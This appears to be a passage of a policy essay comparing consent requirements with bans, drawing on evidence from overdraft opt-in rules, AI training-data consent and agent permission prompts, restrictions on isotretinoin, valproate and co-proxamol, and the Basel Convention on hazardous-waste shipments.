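In 2010 a new federal rule prohibited banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit-card payments unless the customer had opted in. Cheques and recurring payments were exempt because customers generally wanted the bank to cover them. The regulators expected most customers to stay with the default out of inertia. They cited research on workplace pensions, where automatic enrolment had greatly increased participation, to over 85% of new employees in one study.

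The regulators also foresaw that banks would try to get around the rule. Customers had to receive a separate notice of the fees and then agree through an active step, such as ticking a box or speaking to an employee. The bank then had to confirm the choice in writing, tell customers that they could reverse it, and give people who refused the same account terms as people who agreed. On paper, these requirements meet most of the tests for valid consent.

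Willis documents how banks worked around the default, mostly within the letter of the rule:

- *They made agreeing easy.* Banks sent out stamped reply cards, added a button to cash machines and stationed employees next to the machines. They telephoned frequent overdrafters at home.
- *They turned the default into a question.* New customers had to tick either yes or no to open an account. Some existing customers could not reach online banking until they answered, so inertia no longer favoured no.
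- *They presented refusal as a loss.* Letters urged customers not to "lose" their protection. One bank employee said that almost everyone agreed after hearing that a yes would keep the account as it was.
- *They kept asking.* In one survey, almost half of the people who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

Some banks also broke the equal-terms rule by giving customers who opted in until the end of the day to cover a shortfall.

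Customers who had overdrawn most often were the most likely to agree. The table combines one large bank's figures with data from several large banks studied by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over the rule.

| Customers | Share who opted in by late 2010 |
|---|---|
| One large bank: 10 or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
| One large bank: 4 to 9 a year | 41% |
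| One large bank: fewer than 4 a year | 21% |
| CFPB sample: more than 10 in half a year | 45% |
| CFPB sample: 4 to 10 in half a year | 35% |
| CFPB sample: all accounts | 15% |

At the banks with the most opt-ins, 66% of heavy users had agreed by the end of 2010. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers, and community banks that offered the service reported a 60% opt-in rate across all accounts.

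The default looks successful when measured by the share of accounts that opted in. *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* (Sarin, 2018) calls Willis's reading too pessimistic. It reports opt-in rates of 16% for existing accounts and 22% for new ones, compared with 100% at most banks before the rule. It also says some large banks gave up overdrafts because of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. One of its examples is JPMorgan Chase, whose sales tactics also appear in Willis's article, so the two papers may be describing different years.

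The default had a much smaller effect on fees. If the 14% of customers who paid 90% of the fees opted in at the CFPB's 45% rate for heavy users, about 10% of everyone else must have opted in to bring the total to 15% of accounts. Customers who opted in would then have accounted for about 41% of the old fees, and if the average fee rose from $27 to $33, the banks would have kept about half of their revenue from these fees. This estimate is rough because the two sources define heavy users differently. Willis cites an industry estimate that total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that figure includes fees on cheques and recurring payments, which the rule did not cover.

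The large bank's figures can also be put into the break-even test. If overdraft cover is harmful for the heaviest users and useful for occasional ones, the consent requirement stopped 47% of the harmful uses (q = 0.47) and 79% of the useful ones (f = 0.79), which is worse than if people had refused at random. In the earlier example, a fifth of harmful uses survived a ban and consent stopped only 10% of good uses, so consent was better whenever q was above 0.29. With f at 0.79, a ban prevents 4 × (0.53 − 0.2) = 1.32 more harm than consent and destroys 2.4 × (0.21 − 0.05) = 0.38 more benefit, so the ban is better. The harm and benefit values are still invented, but stopping nearly half of the harmful uses clearly isn't enough if the people who refuse are mostly those at little risk.

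### Informed demand or failed screening

Heavy users may have agreed more often because they made an informed choice. People who regularly run short of money have the most use for emergency credit, and they know from experience what it costs. A high opt-in rate among them could therefore mean that the consent requirement worked by limiting the service to people who wanted it. The opt-in rate alone can't show whether this explanation is right, but other evidence can help.

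In a 2012 survey that Willis cites, more than half of those who had recently paid one of these fees did not believe they had opted in, and another 8% did not know whether they had. Of the people who said they had opted in, nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule did not affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, which did not exist. People who agreed for these reasons did not give informed consent, even if they did sign.

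Transaction records show that most people who overdrew had a cheaper option that day, either money in another account or unused credit on a card. It is hard to explain why a customer who knew this would pay $27 to borrow $20.

The most direct test of whether people pay a fee through inattention is to remind them of it and see whether they change their behaviour. Customers who already had the fee in mind should not. *Limited and varying consumer attention* examined a series of surveys, only some of which asked about overdrafts. People who got the overdraft questions were less likely to pay a fee that month, and taking several such surveys reduced their overdrafts for up to two years. They did this by making fewer debit-card payments and cancelling automatic withdrawals, rather than by keeping more money in the account. The effects were significant among people with less education and financial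 literacy. Answering the questions gave people no money or new rights, so many of these overdrafts probably resulted from inattention.

Some people did want overdraft coverage, however. In 2022 the CFPB interviewed 36 people on low and moderate incomes who had experience of overdrafts. According to the CFPB's *Consumer experiences with overdraft programs*, most of those interviewed individually did not remember opting in, and some thought "overdraft protection" meant that the bank would decline the payment. But others had looked for the service when they chose an account. A few thought even high fees were reasonable because they discouraged overspending, and liked that payments would still go through in an emergency. The group was small and unrepresentative, so the interviews do not show how common each view is.

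An experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly. A bank could give some heavy overdraft users its usual sales pitch and others a neutral form stating the yearly cost of their past overdrafts, then compare the share of each group that agreed. If the rates were similar, that would be good evidence for the informed-demand explanation. Banks have the data to run this experiment but little incentive to do so.

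The evidence so far suggests that the opt-in failed to screen out many harmful overdrafts, while a minority of customers knowingly wanted the service. This favours a rule that lowers the cost of a mistake without ending the service, and the CFPB adopted one in December 2024. Under the rule, banks could charge no more than $5, charge a price that only covered their costs, or make the disclosures that the law requires for other loans (Congressional Research Service, *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule*, 2025). The rule applied to banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports an estimate that it would have cut overdraft revenue by nearly $5 billion a year.

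The cap never took effect. Congress voted to repeal it, and President Trump signed the repeal on 9 May 2025, five months before the cap was due to start. According to American Banker's *Trump signs CRAs for overdraft, larger participant rules*, the repeal also bars the CFPB from adopting a significantly similar rule. Customers still had to rely mainly on the 2010 opt-in.

### What generative AI adds

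An overdraft customer can learn the fee by reading the notice, but someone who agrees to let a company train a generative AI model on their data cannot learn what the model will later produce, because nobody knows. People can agree to the use of their data, but they cannot meaningfully agree to all the outputs it might make possible, a problem that *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls the "consent gap."

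Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of an actor who records a voice for audiobooks. A model built from the recordings could also make that voice endorse a politician, give financial advice or deliver hate speech. A contract can forbid these uses, and American actors' unions have negotiated agreements that give members some control, but the actor has to anticipate which uses to forbid. Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that companies can infer facts people never disclosed. The retailer Target, for instance, identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products and vitamins.

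Valid consent must also be revocable, but a trained model does not store a person's data in one place where an engineer could delete it. Removing the data's influence may require retraining the model, which is slow and expensive, and Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that even retraining would remove every trace. A company that builds on someone else's model may not have the original data at all, so it can't tell whose consent it would need. So for many AI uses, two of the tests for valid consent are very hard to meet, even with a perfect request form.

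One response to this is to restrict harmful outputs directly, whatever people agreed to when they handed over the data. The other is to stop requiring consent for training, as the Council's October 2026 position does. Cornelißen explains that this position would confirm in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI systems on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. People would have a right to object. Many companies already rely on this legal basis, so the change would mostly settle a dispute, but it would also treat people who do nothing as if they had said yes.

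Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) report in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that firms have been quietly rewriting their terms of service so they can train AI on more user data. For encrypted messaging, where only the sender and recipients can read a message, the researchers recommend that AI assistants stay off until users opt in. They also raise the problem of group consent, since one member of a chat may switch on an assistant that processes what the others wrote.

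AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running commands or sending email for a user, raise the problem of repeated requests again, because an agent may ask permission many times in an hour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. As with cookies, this rate doesn't measure how well people screen requests, because most of the actions may have been harmless.

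People might stop checking requests because almost all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Someone who approves everything will be right 999 times out of 1,000 and will make a mistake about once every 20 days, perhaps without noticing. Approving any single request unchecked is reasonable, but someone who always does so will catch none of the harmful ones.

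Developers have partly replaced these requests with fixed limits. A sandbox prevents an agent from reaching files or websites outside a permitted area, even if the user would have agreed to it. Anthropic found in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The software in effect bans some actions, which leaves fewer and more informative requests about the rest.

### Choices that people do use

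People do refuse some requests. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt gives similar prominence to the options to allow tracking and to ask the app not to track. Estimates of the share of people who allow it range from under a fifth to about half, partly because some analytics firms count all users and others count only those who saw the prompt. Even by the higher estimates, very large numbers of people refused tracking that apps had previously done by default.

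Apple's prompt differs from a cookie banner mainly in who controls the request. Apple wrote the prompt, and app makers can add only a short explanation. If someone refuses, the app cannot keep showing the prompt, and Apple's rules forbid it to withhold features in return. People can also turn off all such requests with one setting, much as the EU's browser signal would have allowed. The overdraft rule had nearly the same aims, but it let the banks control how they asked customers for consent.

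Apple's prompt also has weaknesses. Apple sells advertising too, and in 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it introduced the system. A refusal blocks an app's access to the phone's advertising identifier, but the app may try to recognise the phone in other ways. Apple prohibits this but cannot easily detect it.

Sarin makes a different case for keeping choice, arguing that people overlook overdraft fees because they don't see them when they spend. A text message just before the fee applies is simple, and the customer doesn't have to remember it for months. She thinks this is better than the ban on overdrafts that Willis and others have proposed, because people who want to pay the fee still can. The survey evidence supports her on one point, that a reminder can change what people do even when their options stay the same.

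Britain tried something similar from 2018, when its competition regulator required banks to enrol customers automatically in text alerts about overdrafts. Its financial regulator later extended the rule. *Curbing Overdrafts with Text Alerts*, a summary of research on the policy, reports that the alerts helped but did not solve the problem. Customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts, often by using savings or cheaper credit, and banks continued to profit from their mistakes.

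Sarin also examines whether banks make up for lost fees by raising other charges, which matters for any ban. When Congress capped the fees that merchants pay on debit-card purchases, banks raised charges on customers' accounts, and some poorer customers could no longer afford one. But limits on credit-card penalty fees led to no such increase. She thinks the difference lies in whether customers notice the price. Her evidence therefore counts less against restrictions than her conclusion suggests, because it implies regulators can sometimes cut a hidden fee without pushing up others.

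An alert works best when the harm is close, visible and reversible. For example, someone who gets a text at noon can move money before the evening. A message couldn't give the voice actor a similar chance, because someone else will make the harmful recording, perhaps years later.

### When the screening rate is high

Willis identifies four conditions under which a protective default is likely to fail: a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to consumers, the decision is confusing, and consumers are unsure what they want. All four were present for overdrafts. Pension enrolment succeeded largely because employers, pension providers and most workers wanted the same outcome. A lawmaker who wants consent to screen well should therefore look first at how much the party asking for it gains when people agree, especially the people most at risk. If those people are also its most profitable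 customers, it will concentrate its efforts on them.

If the asker has an interest in the answer, somebody else needs to set the request's wording, limit how often it appears and make sure that people lose nothing by refusing. Apple can do this because every app depends on its system. A government can write similar rules, but enforcing them brings back the cost K of finding out what each person saw and understood. Willis doubts that rules on presentation are enough, partly because the American constitution protects commercial speech, and she concludes that defaults of this kind usually also need substantive limits on the product.

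People also have to be able to make the decision, which means they need to know roughly what will happen, face few enough requests to consider each one, and bear most of the consequences themselves. A request made shortly before a visible downside meets these conditions better than a form signed at the start of a long relationship. Open-ended permission to train a model meets hardly any of them.

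Regulators can check whether a consent requirement is working by asking a sample of people what they agreed to and by comparing refusal rates between people at high and low risk of harm. In the overdraft data, 47% of the heaviest users stayed out of overdraft coverage, compared with 79% of the lightest. If a consent requirement for an AI service produced the same pattern, it would mostly be stopping use by people at low risk, and a low overall acceptance rate would not justify keeping it.

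## Medicines: from signed risk forms to restriction and withdrawal

Banks could sell overdraft cover to anyone who consented, but a patient who wants a prescription medicine also needs a doctor's agreement. The prescription requirement is therefore a conditional ban, and the doctor who decides whether to lift it usually has less to gain from the sale than a bank does. When a drug proves dangerous, regulators can require more of the patient, such as a signature acknowledging the risk, or more of the professionals. They can also take the drug off the market.

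American and British regulators have used signed risk forms, restrictions and withdrawal for medicines. In the United States, the acne drug isotretinoin first carried printed warnings, then also required a consent form, and finally came under a registry that can stop a pharmacist from dispensing it. In England, prescribing the epilepsy drug valproate first required a signed risk form and later required approval by two specialists. The UK withdrew the painkiller co-proxamol.

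Isotretinoin and valproate mainly endanger an unborn child, who cannot consent. But the patient usually cares about that child, whereas Ana in the earlier example had no reason to care about Ben. These drugs are therefore a more favorable test of signed consent than most cases of harm to third parties.

### A consent form that nobody checked

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that other treatments do not, but it causes birth defects. In *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues (2025) report that 20–35% of exposed foetuses have major defects. A further 30–60% may have cognitive or developmental problems without a visible defect.

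Isotretinoin reached American pharmacies in 1982 with a warning on the package insert. Reports of malformations followed within about a year and continued despite bolder warnings. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006), the manufacturer, Roche, started a programme in 1988 in which it told doctors to have every female patient sign a consent form, take a pregnancy test and choose two methods of contraception. The package insert listed these steps as requirements, but nobody enforced them.

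Roche paid for an evaluation among women who volunteered. Of these women, 99% remembered being warned to avoid pregnancy, but 36% had started treatment without a pregnancy test. The evaluation found 3.4 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment, and a later study found 2.8.

A new scheme in 2002 required doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that a female patient had had two negative pregnancy tests and had chosen her contraception. Pharmacists could fill only prescriptions with a sticker. Most women (92%) remembered the sticker, but 34% of those who could become pregnant had not had both tests, and 54% of those who were sexually active did not use two methods of contraception. The pregnancy rate hardly changed. No one verified what the doctors certified, and patients' signatures had failed for much the same reason.

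These women were better informed than most people who click on a cookie banner or opt in to overdrafts. Under the sticker scheme, 98% knew that they must not become pregnant. The most common reasons they gave for becoming pregnant were failed attempts at abstinence, ineffective or irregularly used contraception, and unexpected sex. A consent form records what someone intends on the day they sign, but avoiding pregnancy takes consistent behaviour throughout a five- or six-month course.

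The form may not teach patients much either. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a randomised trial of the agreement form that American regulators require for the abortion drug mifepristone. Patients tested after reading and signing the form knew no more about the treatment than patients tested before seeing it.

### How iPLEDGE works

In February 2004, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended registering every patient, prescriber and pharmacy and tying pregnancy tests more closely to dispensing, according to FDA slides on the drug's history. The result was iPLEDGE, a single registry for all makers' versions of isotretinoin, which became mandatory on 1 March 2006. As Abroms and colleagues describe the original design, a female patient's treatment went through these steps:

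1. The patient, the doctor, the pharmacy and the wholesaler all register, and the patient signs a consent form.
2. Before treatment starts, the doctor enters two negative pregnancy tests and the two methods of contraception that the patient has agreed to use.
3. Every month, the doctor enters a new negative test and confirms that counselling has taken place. The patient separately names her contraceptives, which must match the doctor's entry, and answers questions about the risk. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* adds that both have to do this within seven days of the test.
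4. The pharmacist asks the system for an authorisation, and gets one only if every earlier step is complete.

In the United States, each authorisation covers at most 30 days' supply, with no refills, according to NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026).

Patients still sign the consent form, but the pharmacist no longer relies on it. In terms of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the registry lowers K, the cost of finding a breach. An inspector checking whether a yellow sticker was accurate had to open the patient's file, whereas a missing authorisation is visible at the pharmacy counter.

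However, the registry only checks that people have made the required entries, and those entries can be wrong. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patients' charts, found so much conflicting data that it questioned whether the system works as designed.

### Did fetal exposures fall?

Published reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE reduced the risk of exposure to isotretinoin during pregnancy compared with the sticker scheme. Khiali, Gharekhani and Entezari-Maleki (2018), in *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, report a significant reduction, but Brzeziński and colleagues report no significant reduction.

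The original study shows that Khiali and colleagues misreported its result. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, followed 8,344 female patients of the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente over the two years before the change and the two years after it. The patients had 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 exposed pregnancies. The rate of exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.69). The adjusted risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the earlier risk (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.61).

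iPLEDGE may still have had an effect. The interval is compatible with a cut of nearly two-thirds and with a rise of more than half. The published rates imply about 18 exposures before the change and 11 after it. Even if the registry had halved the risk, leaving six or seven exposures afterwards, a study of this size would probably have missed the difference.

In *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure*, Shin, Niu and colleagues (2010) reported a preliminary analysis of the southern Californian patients alone. They counted eight exposures before iPLEDGE and six after it, but the rate rose. Risk fell by 55% among patients under 21 and increased by 46% among older ones. Estimates based on only 14 pregnancies are unstable, so neither percentage deserves much weight.

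National reports cover far more pregnancies but are harder to interpret. Reports to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011, according to the Harvard Gazette. The peak coincided with the registry's first year, when doctors had a new reason to report pregnancies, so part of the later fall may reflect changes in reporting. An editorial summarised in NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy* argues that these data cannot show whether iPLEDGE works, only that exposures continue at an unacceptable level.

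Canada allows a rough comparison because its programme is voluntary and relies on written consent, two pregnancy tests and two methods of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, an article on press coverage of drug-safety research, reports 186 to 367 pregnancies during treatment among 59,271 female patients in four provinces, depending on the definition. The resulting rate of 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses includes Kaiser's rate under the much stricter American system. This comparison shows no sign that the registry has a large benefit, but it cannot prove that the registry is useless, because the two populations may differ in age, contraception and access to care.

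Both countries' rates are also far below the general rate of unintended pregnancy in the United States. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing by the drug's manufacturers, gives that rate as 45 a year per 1,000 women and girls aged 15 to 44. The manufacturers caution against direct comparison. Still, even the weaker programmes may have prevented many pregnancies by warning patients and making them plan.

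The timing of pregnancies helps explain why stricter dispensing controls added so little. Abroms and colleagues report that under the sticker scheme, about 13% of exposed pregnancies had begun before treatment. A registry that enforces the first tests can prevent nearly all of those exposures. Another 32% occurred in the month after treatment, when the pharmacist had no further packet to withhold. The remaining 55% or so began during treatment, when a monthly test detects a pregnancy only after the exposure. Steven Feldman, the dermatologist who argues the more sceptical side in the same article, points out that testing does not prevent pregnancy and that finding one early does not undo the harm.

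If the registry had eliminated the first 13% and changed nothing else, Kaiser's rate would have fallen from 3.11 to about 2.7 per 1,000. The study found 2.67. The match may be luck because there were so few cases, but one would expect a drop of about this size from a registry that controls the supply of a drug but not what patients do at home.

### Valproate: from one signature to three

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, her child has an 11% risk of a congenital malformation and a 30–40% risk of a neurodevelopmental disorder, according to *Valproate*, a notice in Drug Safety Update, the bulletin of Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Epilepsy, unlike severe acne, can be dangerous to leave untreated, so the regulator could not simply tell women to stop taking the drug.

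Official advice was already to prescribe valproate to women and girls only if other treatments were ineffective or not tolerated. In April 2018 the MHRA added a Pregnancy Prevention Programme, which required a yearly specialist review and a signed form acknowledging the risk. The form was a consent requirement, but the programme as a whole was a conditional ban, since a woman who was willing to sign still could not have the drug if another one suited her.

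By 2022 the regulator had concluded that this was not enough. Valproate use by female patients had fallen 30% since 2018 but had levelled off, according to MHRA's *Valproate* (2025), and doctors were still prescribing it in months when the patient was pregnant. The national register added 17 such women between October 2021 and March 2022. Drug Safety Update reported concerns that the rules were "not being consistently followed", but it did not count the missing forms. A count would have helped to distinguish women who never saw the form from women who signed it and became pregnant anyway, since the two problems have different remedies.

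The new rule gave patients even less control over the decision. Since January 2024, patients under 55 of either sex may start valproate only if two specialists independently document that the alternatives are ineffective or that the patient cannot tolerate them. Women already taking the drug need a second specialist's signature at one annual review. A woman may need two specialists' signatures as well as her own.

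MHRA's *Prescribing data related to the use of valproate in females and males* tracks valproate prescribing in a large sample of English general practices. The table shows new prescriptions per 100,000 people aged 16 to 44 in each quarter. The middle figure for men is calculated from the 63% fall the MHRA reports.

| New valproate prescriptions | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2018 | 2.8 | 6.86 |
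| Around the November 2023 alert | 0.76 | about 4.0 |
| April to June 2024 | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| Fall before the alert | 73% | about 42% |
| Fall after the alert | 17% | 63% |

The November 2023 alert told health services to prepare for the two-specialist rule. About 94% of the total fall among women came before the alert, so the rule cannot have caused most of it, although the regulator had announced its plans in December 2022. By late 2023 few women were starting valproate, and most of those who did may have had no good alternative. The database holds about 16.5 million patients, presumably half of them female, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.63 amounts to at most about 11 women a quarter.

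No earlier programme covered men, and their new prescriptions fell sharply once the rule was pending. This is the better evidence that requiring specialists' approval changes what doctors prescribe. But men's new prescriptions had already fallen by about two-fifths before the alert, without any such restriction, so something else was also reducing them.

That earlier decline allows a rough estimate of the 2018 programme's effect. Before the alert, new prescriptions fell to 58% of their starting level for men and 27% for women. If women's prescriptions would otherwise have followed the men's trend, the programme roughly halved them. That is a large assumption, because doctors had different reasons to worry about each sex, and MHRA itself warns against treating the dates of its measures as evidence of cause. Even if the programme did have this effect, the figures don't separate the effect of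 the signed form from that of the rule that other treatments must come first.

The restriction probably did patients less harm than the fall in prescribing suggests, since many had another drug to take. Valproate's share of first treatments for epilepsy fell from 15% to 3% among women after April 2018, and from 29% to 4% among men after January 2024. Doctors turned mainly to lamotrigine and levetiracetam, which the regulator's safety review did not link to more birth defects than usual. The prescribing data do not show how well the substitutes controlled seizures or mood, so the expert group overseeing the rule asked for data on unintended consequences.

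Restricting new prescriptions also does little about people who already take a drug. The share of men on valproate fell only 14% between early 2018 and mid-2024, against 56% for women. Regulators had planned to require men already on the drug to see two specialists too, but their advisers dropped the idea in September 2024. The possible risk to a child whose father takes valproate was much lower than the risk from taking it in pregnancy, and the MHRA reports that a second review was unlikely to reduce it further and would have significantly burdened clinics.

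### Co-proxamol: when no signature would do

Co-proxamol was a prescription painkiller, so every patient who took it legally had a doctor's approval. But it was involved in about a fifth of suicides by drug poisoning in England and Wales in the late 1990s. In January 2005, after a review that also raised doubts about how well the drug worked, British regulators announced that they would withdraw it by the end of 2007. They told doctors not to start new patients on it in the meantime and to move existing patients to alternatives where possible.

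*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths after the announcement with the trend over the previous seven years, accounting for the fact that deaths involving the drug were already falling. Between 2005 and 2010, suicides and deaths where the coroner left the intent open were 61% lower than the trend predicted, or about 500 fewer deaths. Including accidental poisonings, there were about 600 fewer. The yearly average fell from 228 in 1998–2004 to 19 in 2008–2010.

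Withdrawing a drug, like banning a hazardous pesticide, can fail if people turn to something equally dangerous. Doctors did prescribe more of the substitutes, with prescriptions for six other painkillers rising 15% above trend, leaving out anti-inflammatory drugs, which were in decline for other reasons. Deaths involving other painkillers rose by an estimated four each quarter, but the increase was not statistically significant (the interval runs from eight fewer to 16 more). Deaths from co-proxamol fell by an estimated 21 each quarter.

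But the total number of suicides did not fall. The estimated change was 11 more a quarter, with an interval from 81 fewer to 104 more, which is too wide to detect a real fall of 21. Hawton and colleagues suggest that the recession from 2008 may have hidden the benefit. They did not assess deaths from causes other than poisoning, though they thought a large shift to those causes unlikely. Accidental and other poisonings from drugs outside the study's list increased, and they link this mainly to methadone and benzodiazepines. The evidence is strong that the withdrawal prevented deaths from this drug, fairly good that other painkillers did not replace it as a cause of death, and inconclusive about suicide as a whole.

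A consent form or a second doctor would probably not have achieved the same result. The danger depended on a crisis that might come months or years after the prescription, and neither the patient nor the doctor could reliably foresee it, so the screening rate q in the break-even test was low whoever did the screening. The value lost, v, was also low for most patients, because they could take another painkiller. After the withdrawal, doctors could still prescribe the drug outside its licence, and some did, but deaths continued to fall, to eight in 2010, or ten including accidents.

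### What a gatekeeper can know

A professional's signature adds most when the professional can answer a question the patient cannot. With valproate, the question is whether another drug would work, and a specialist can judge that better than someone newly diagnosed with epilepsy. If the specialist chooses lamotrigine, the patient avoids the risk from valproate without having to do anything more. An isotretinoin patient usually knows the main danger as well as the dermatologist does. Severe acne also has fewer good alternative treatments, so the doctor often approves the drug, and the outcome then depends on the patient's contraception.

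Professionals' compliance also needs checking. Khiali and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which dermatologists said they followed the European isotretinoin programme about 90% of the time but did so 25% of the time. Their review got the Kaiser result wrong, so this figure warrants some caution, but Estonian records also suggest poor compliance. Brzeziński and colleagues report that 64.7% of 2,575 women treated there had no record of effective contraception, although the European rules require both effective contraception and a signed risk form. There were 17 pregnancies, or 6.6 per 1,000 women.

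Requiring two specialists to decide independently makes the outcome less dependent on one doctor's habits. The published prescribing figures do not include how often the second specialist disagrees with the first. If disagreement is rare, the rule may work mainly by making valproate more trouble to prescribe. That could still protect patients when the alternatives are good, but it would also burden the people who need the drug most, because they have to go through the whole procedure. The expert group on valproate passed on concerns about patients' autonomy and asked for more flexibility.

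Strict procedures can lead some patients to stop treatment early. In a study of 569 young women in Poland, Brzeziński and colleagues compared full compliance with the European programme, including monthly visits to a gynaecologist, with two looser versions. Nobody became pregnant in any group. At the Estonian rate, only about four pregnancies would be expected among this many patients, so the study can't show much about which version prevents them better. But all 27 patients who stopped treatment early were in the strictest group, and they still had acne. They may have stopped because closer monitoring caught side effects sooner, or because some of them grew tired of the visits.

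A registry can also interrupt treatment for people who pose no risk, such as the men enrolled in iPLEDGE. When iPLEDGE moved to new software in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and pharmacists could not dispense without an authorisation. The problems were still interrupting treatment a month later, according to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

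The FDA has since made the system less demanding. Changes approved in February 2026 let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during and after treatment if they take steps to prevent falsified results. They also end the monthly record of counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant. Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting, to help keep pregnant women from starting the drug. In November 2026 the agency ordered similar changes for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs, allowing home tests in some cases and dropping certain patient surveys, as OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports.

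## Hazardous waste and pesticides: consent and bans in the same trade

Governments have applied both a consent requirement and a ban to the trade in hazardous waste. In 1989 they adopted the Basel Convention, a treaty that lets a shipment leave only after the importing country agrees to take it. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment that forbids rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones, even if the poorer country agrees. Customs offices record waste shipments, so researchers can compare the trade before and after countries accepted each rule.

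The consent here comes from a government. Unlike a patient who signs a risk form before taking a drug, the official who approves a shipment may not bear its risks, because they may live far from the dump or recycling yard that receives it.

### How a government agrees to a shipment

In the late 1980s, disposing of a ton of hazardous waste cost $100 to $2,000 in industrialised countries and as little as $2.50 in Africa, according to Krueger (1996), in *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. An Italian company sent almost 4,000 tons of toxic waste to Koko in Nigeria, labelled as building-trade material. Developing countries and environmental groups wanted to ban the trade completely, industrialised countries wanted only a duty to notify the importer, and the two sides compromised on prior informed consent.

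Each country names an authority to handle requests, and a shipment then goes through these steps:

1. The exporting side notifies the importing country, and any country on the route, of what the waste is, why it is leaving and how the recipient will dispose of it.
2. The importing country's authority agrees in writing, refuses or asks for more information.
3. If it agrees, it also confirms that the exporter has a contract with a disposal firm for "environmentally sound" management of the waste.
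4. Only then may the exporting country let the shipment go. A document describing the waste travels with it.
5. The exporter receives confirmation that the disposal has taken place.

If the exporter breaks these rules, it may have to take the waste back. If the importing country approved waste it could not handle safely, that country becomes responsible for disposing of it.

Krueger found weaknesses at several of these steps. The exporting country has to check that a disposal contract exists, but not its terms. Some authorities had no one who could assess a notification. An American official who tried to follow notifications about toxic chemicals sent to Africa found that the authorities there either did not have them or could not understand their implications. Parties did not have to send copies to the treaty's secretariat, so nobody could monitor the system as a whole.

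Some governments also may not have agreed freely. Guinea-Bissau once accepted a plan to take more than 15 million tons of toxic waste for $600 million. Asked why, its trade minister replied, "We need money." The government later cancelled the deal under pressure from campaigners and other African countries.

Refusal rates do not show how well the consent procedure screened shipments. Greenpeace recorded 103 proposals to send hazardous waste to developing countries between 1970 and 1990, and governments refused about 75% of them. Between 1989 and 1993, importing governments refused only 20% of 667 schemes to send waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to non-members. The two counts group countries differently, and exporters were also describing more of their proposals as recycling or further use, 90% in 1993 compared with 30% in 1980–88. The number of countries that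 banned waste imports outright rose from 33 to over 100, so the governments most likely to refuse may no longer have been receiving requests.

### From consent to the Ban Amendment

Critics argued that the consent procedure legitimised the trade. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013) explain in *Waste of Effort?* how the procedure could even increase trade. The Convention generally forbids its parties to trade waste with countries outside the treaty. A country that had lost its trading partners because of this rule could join, approve the shipments it wanted and start importing again under the treaty.

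In response, the Ban Amendment requires members of the OECD and the EU, plus Liechtenstein, to prohibit exports of hazardous waste to all other countries, whether for final disposal or recycling. It did not take effect until 5 December 2019, and the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that it binds only the parties that have accepted it. When it reached the required number of ratifications that September, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea had not ratified it, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019).

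The amendment places duties only on exporting countries. However, the original Convention already let any country prohibit waste imports and required exporting parties to respect that decision.

### Did either rule reduce the trade?

Kellenberg and Levinson tested both rules with UN trade records for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. They added up shipments under 60 customs codes for waste, scrap, ash and similar materials, and separately examined 20 codes that cover almost nothing but hazardous waste. The Ban Amendment was not yet in force as a treaty, but they note that most countries that ratified it did so as part of their domestic law on waste exports.

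Simply comparing shipments before and after ratification is misleading because the whole trade grew from 45 million tonnes in 1992 to 221 million in 2008. After poorer countries ratified the ban, the average yearly shipment they received from a rich country more than tripled, from 42,000 to 136,000 tonnes. These countries may have ratified because their imports were rising, in which case the ban did not cause the increase. A rich country whose exports were already falling would lose little by ratifying, which would make the ban look effective even if it was not.

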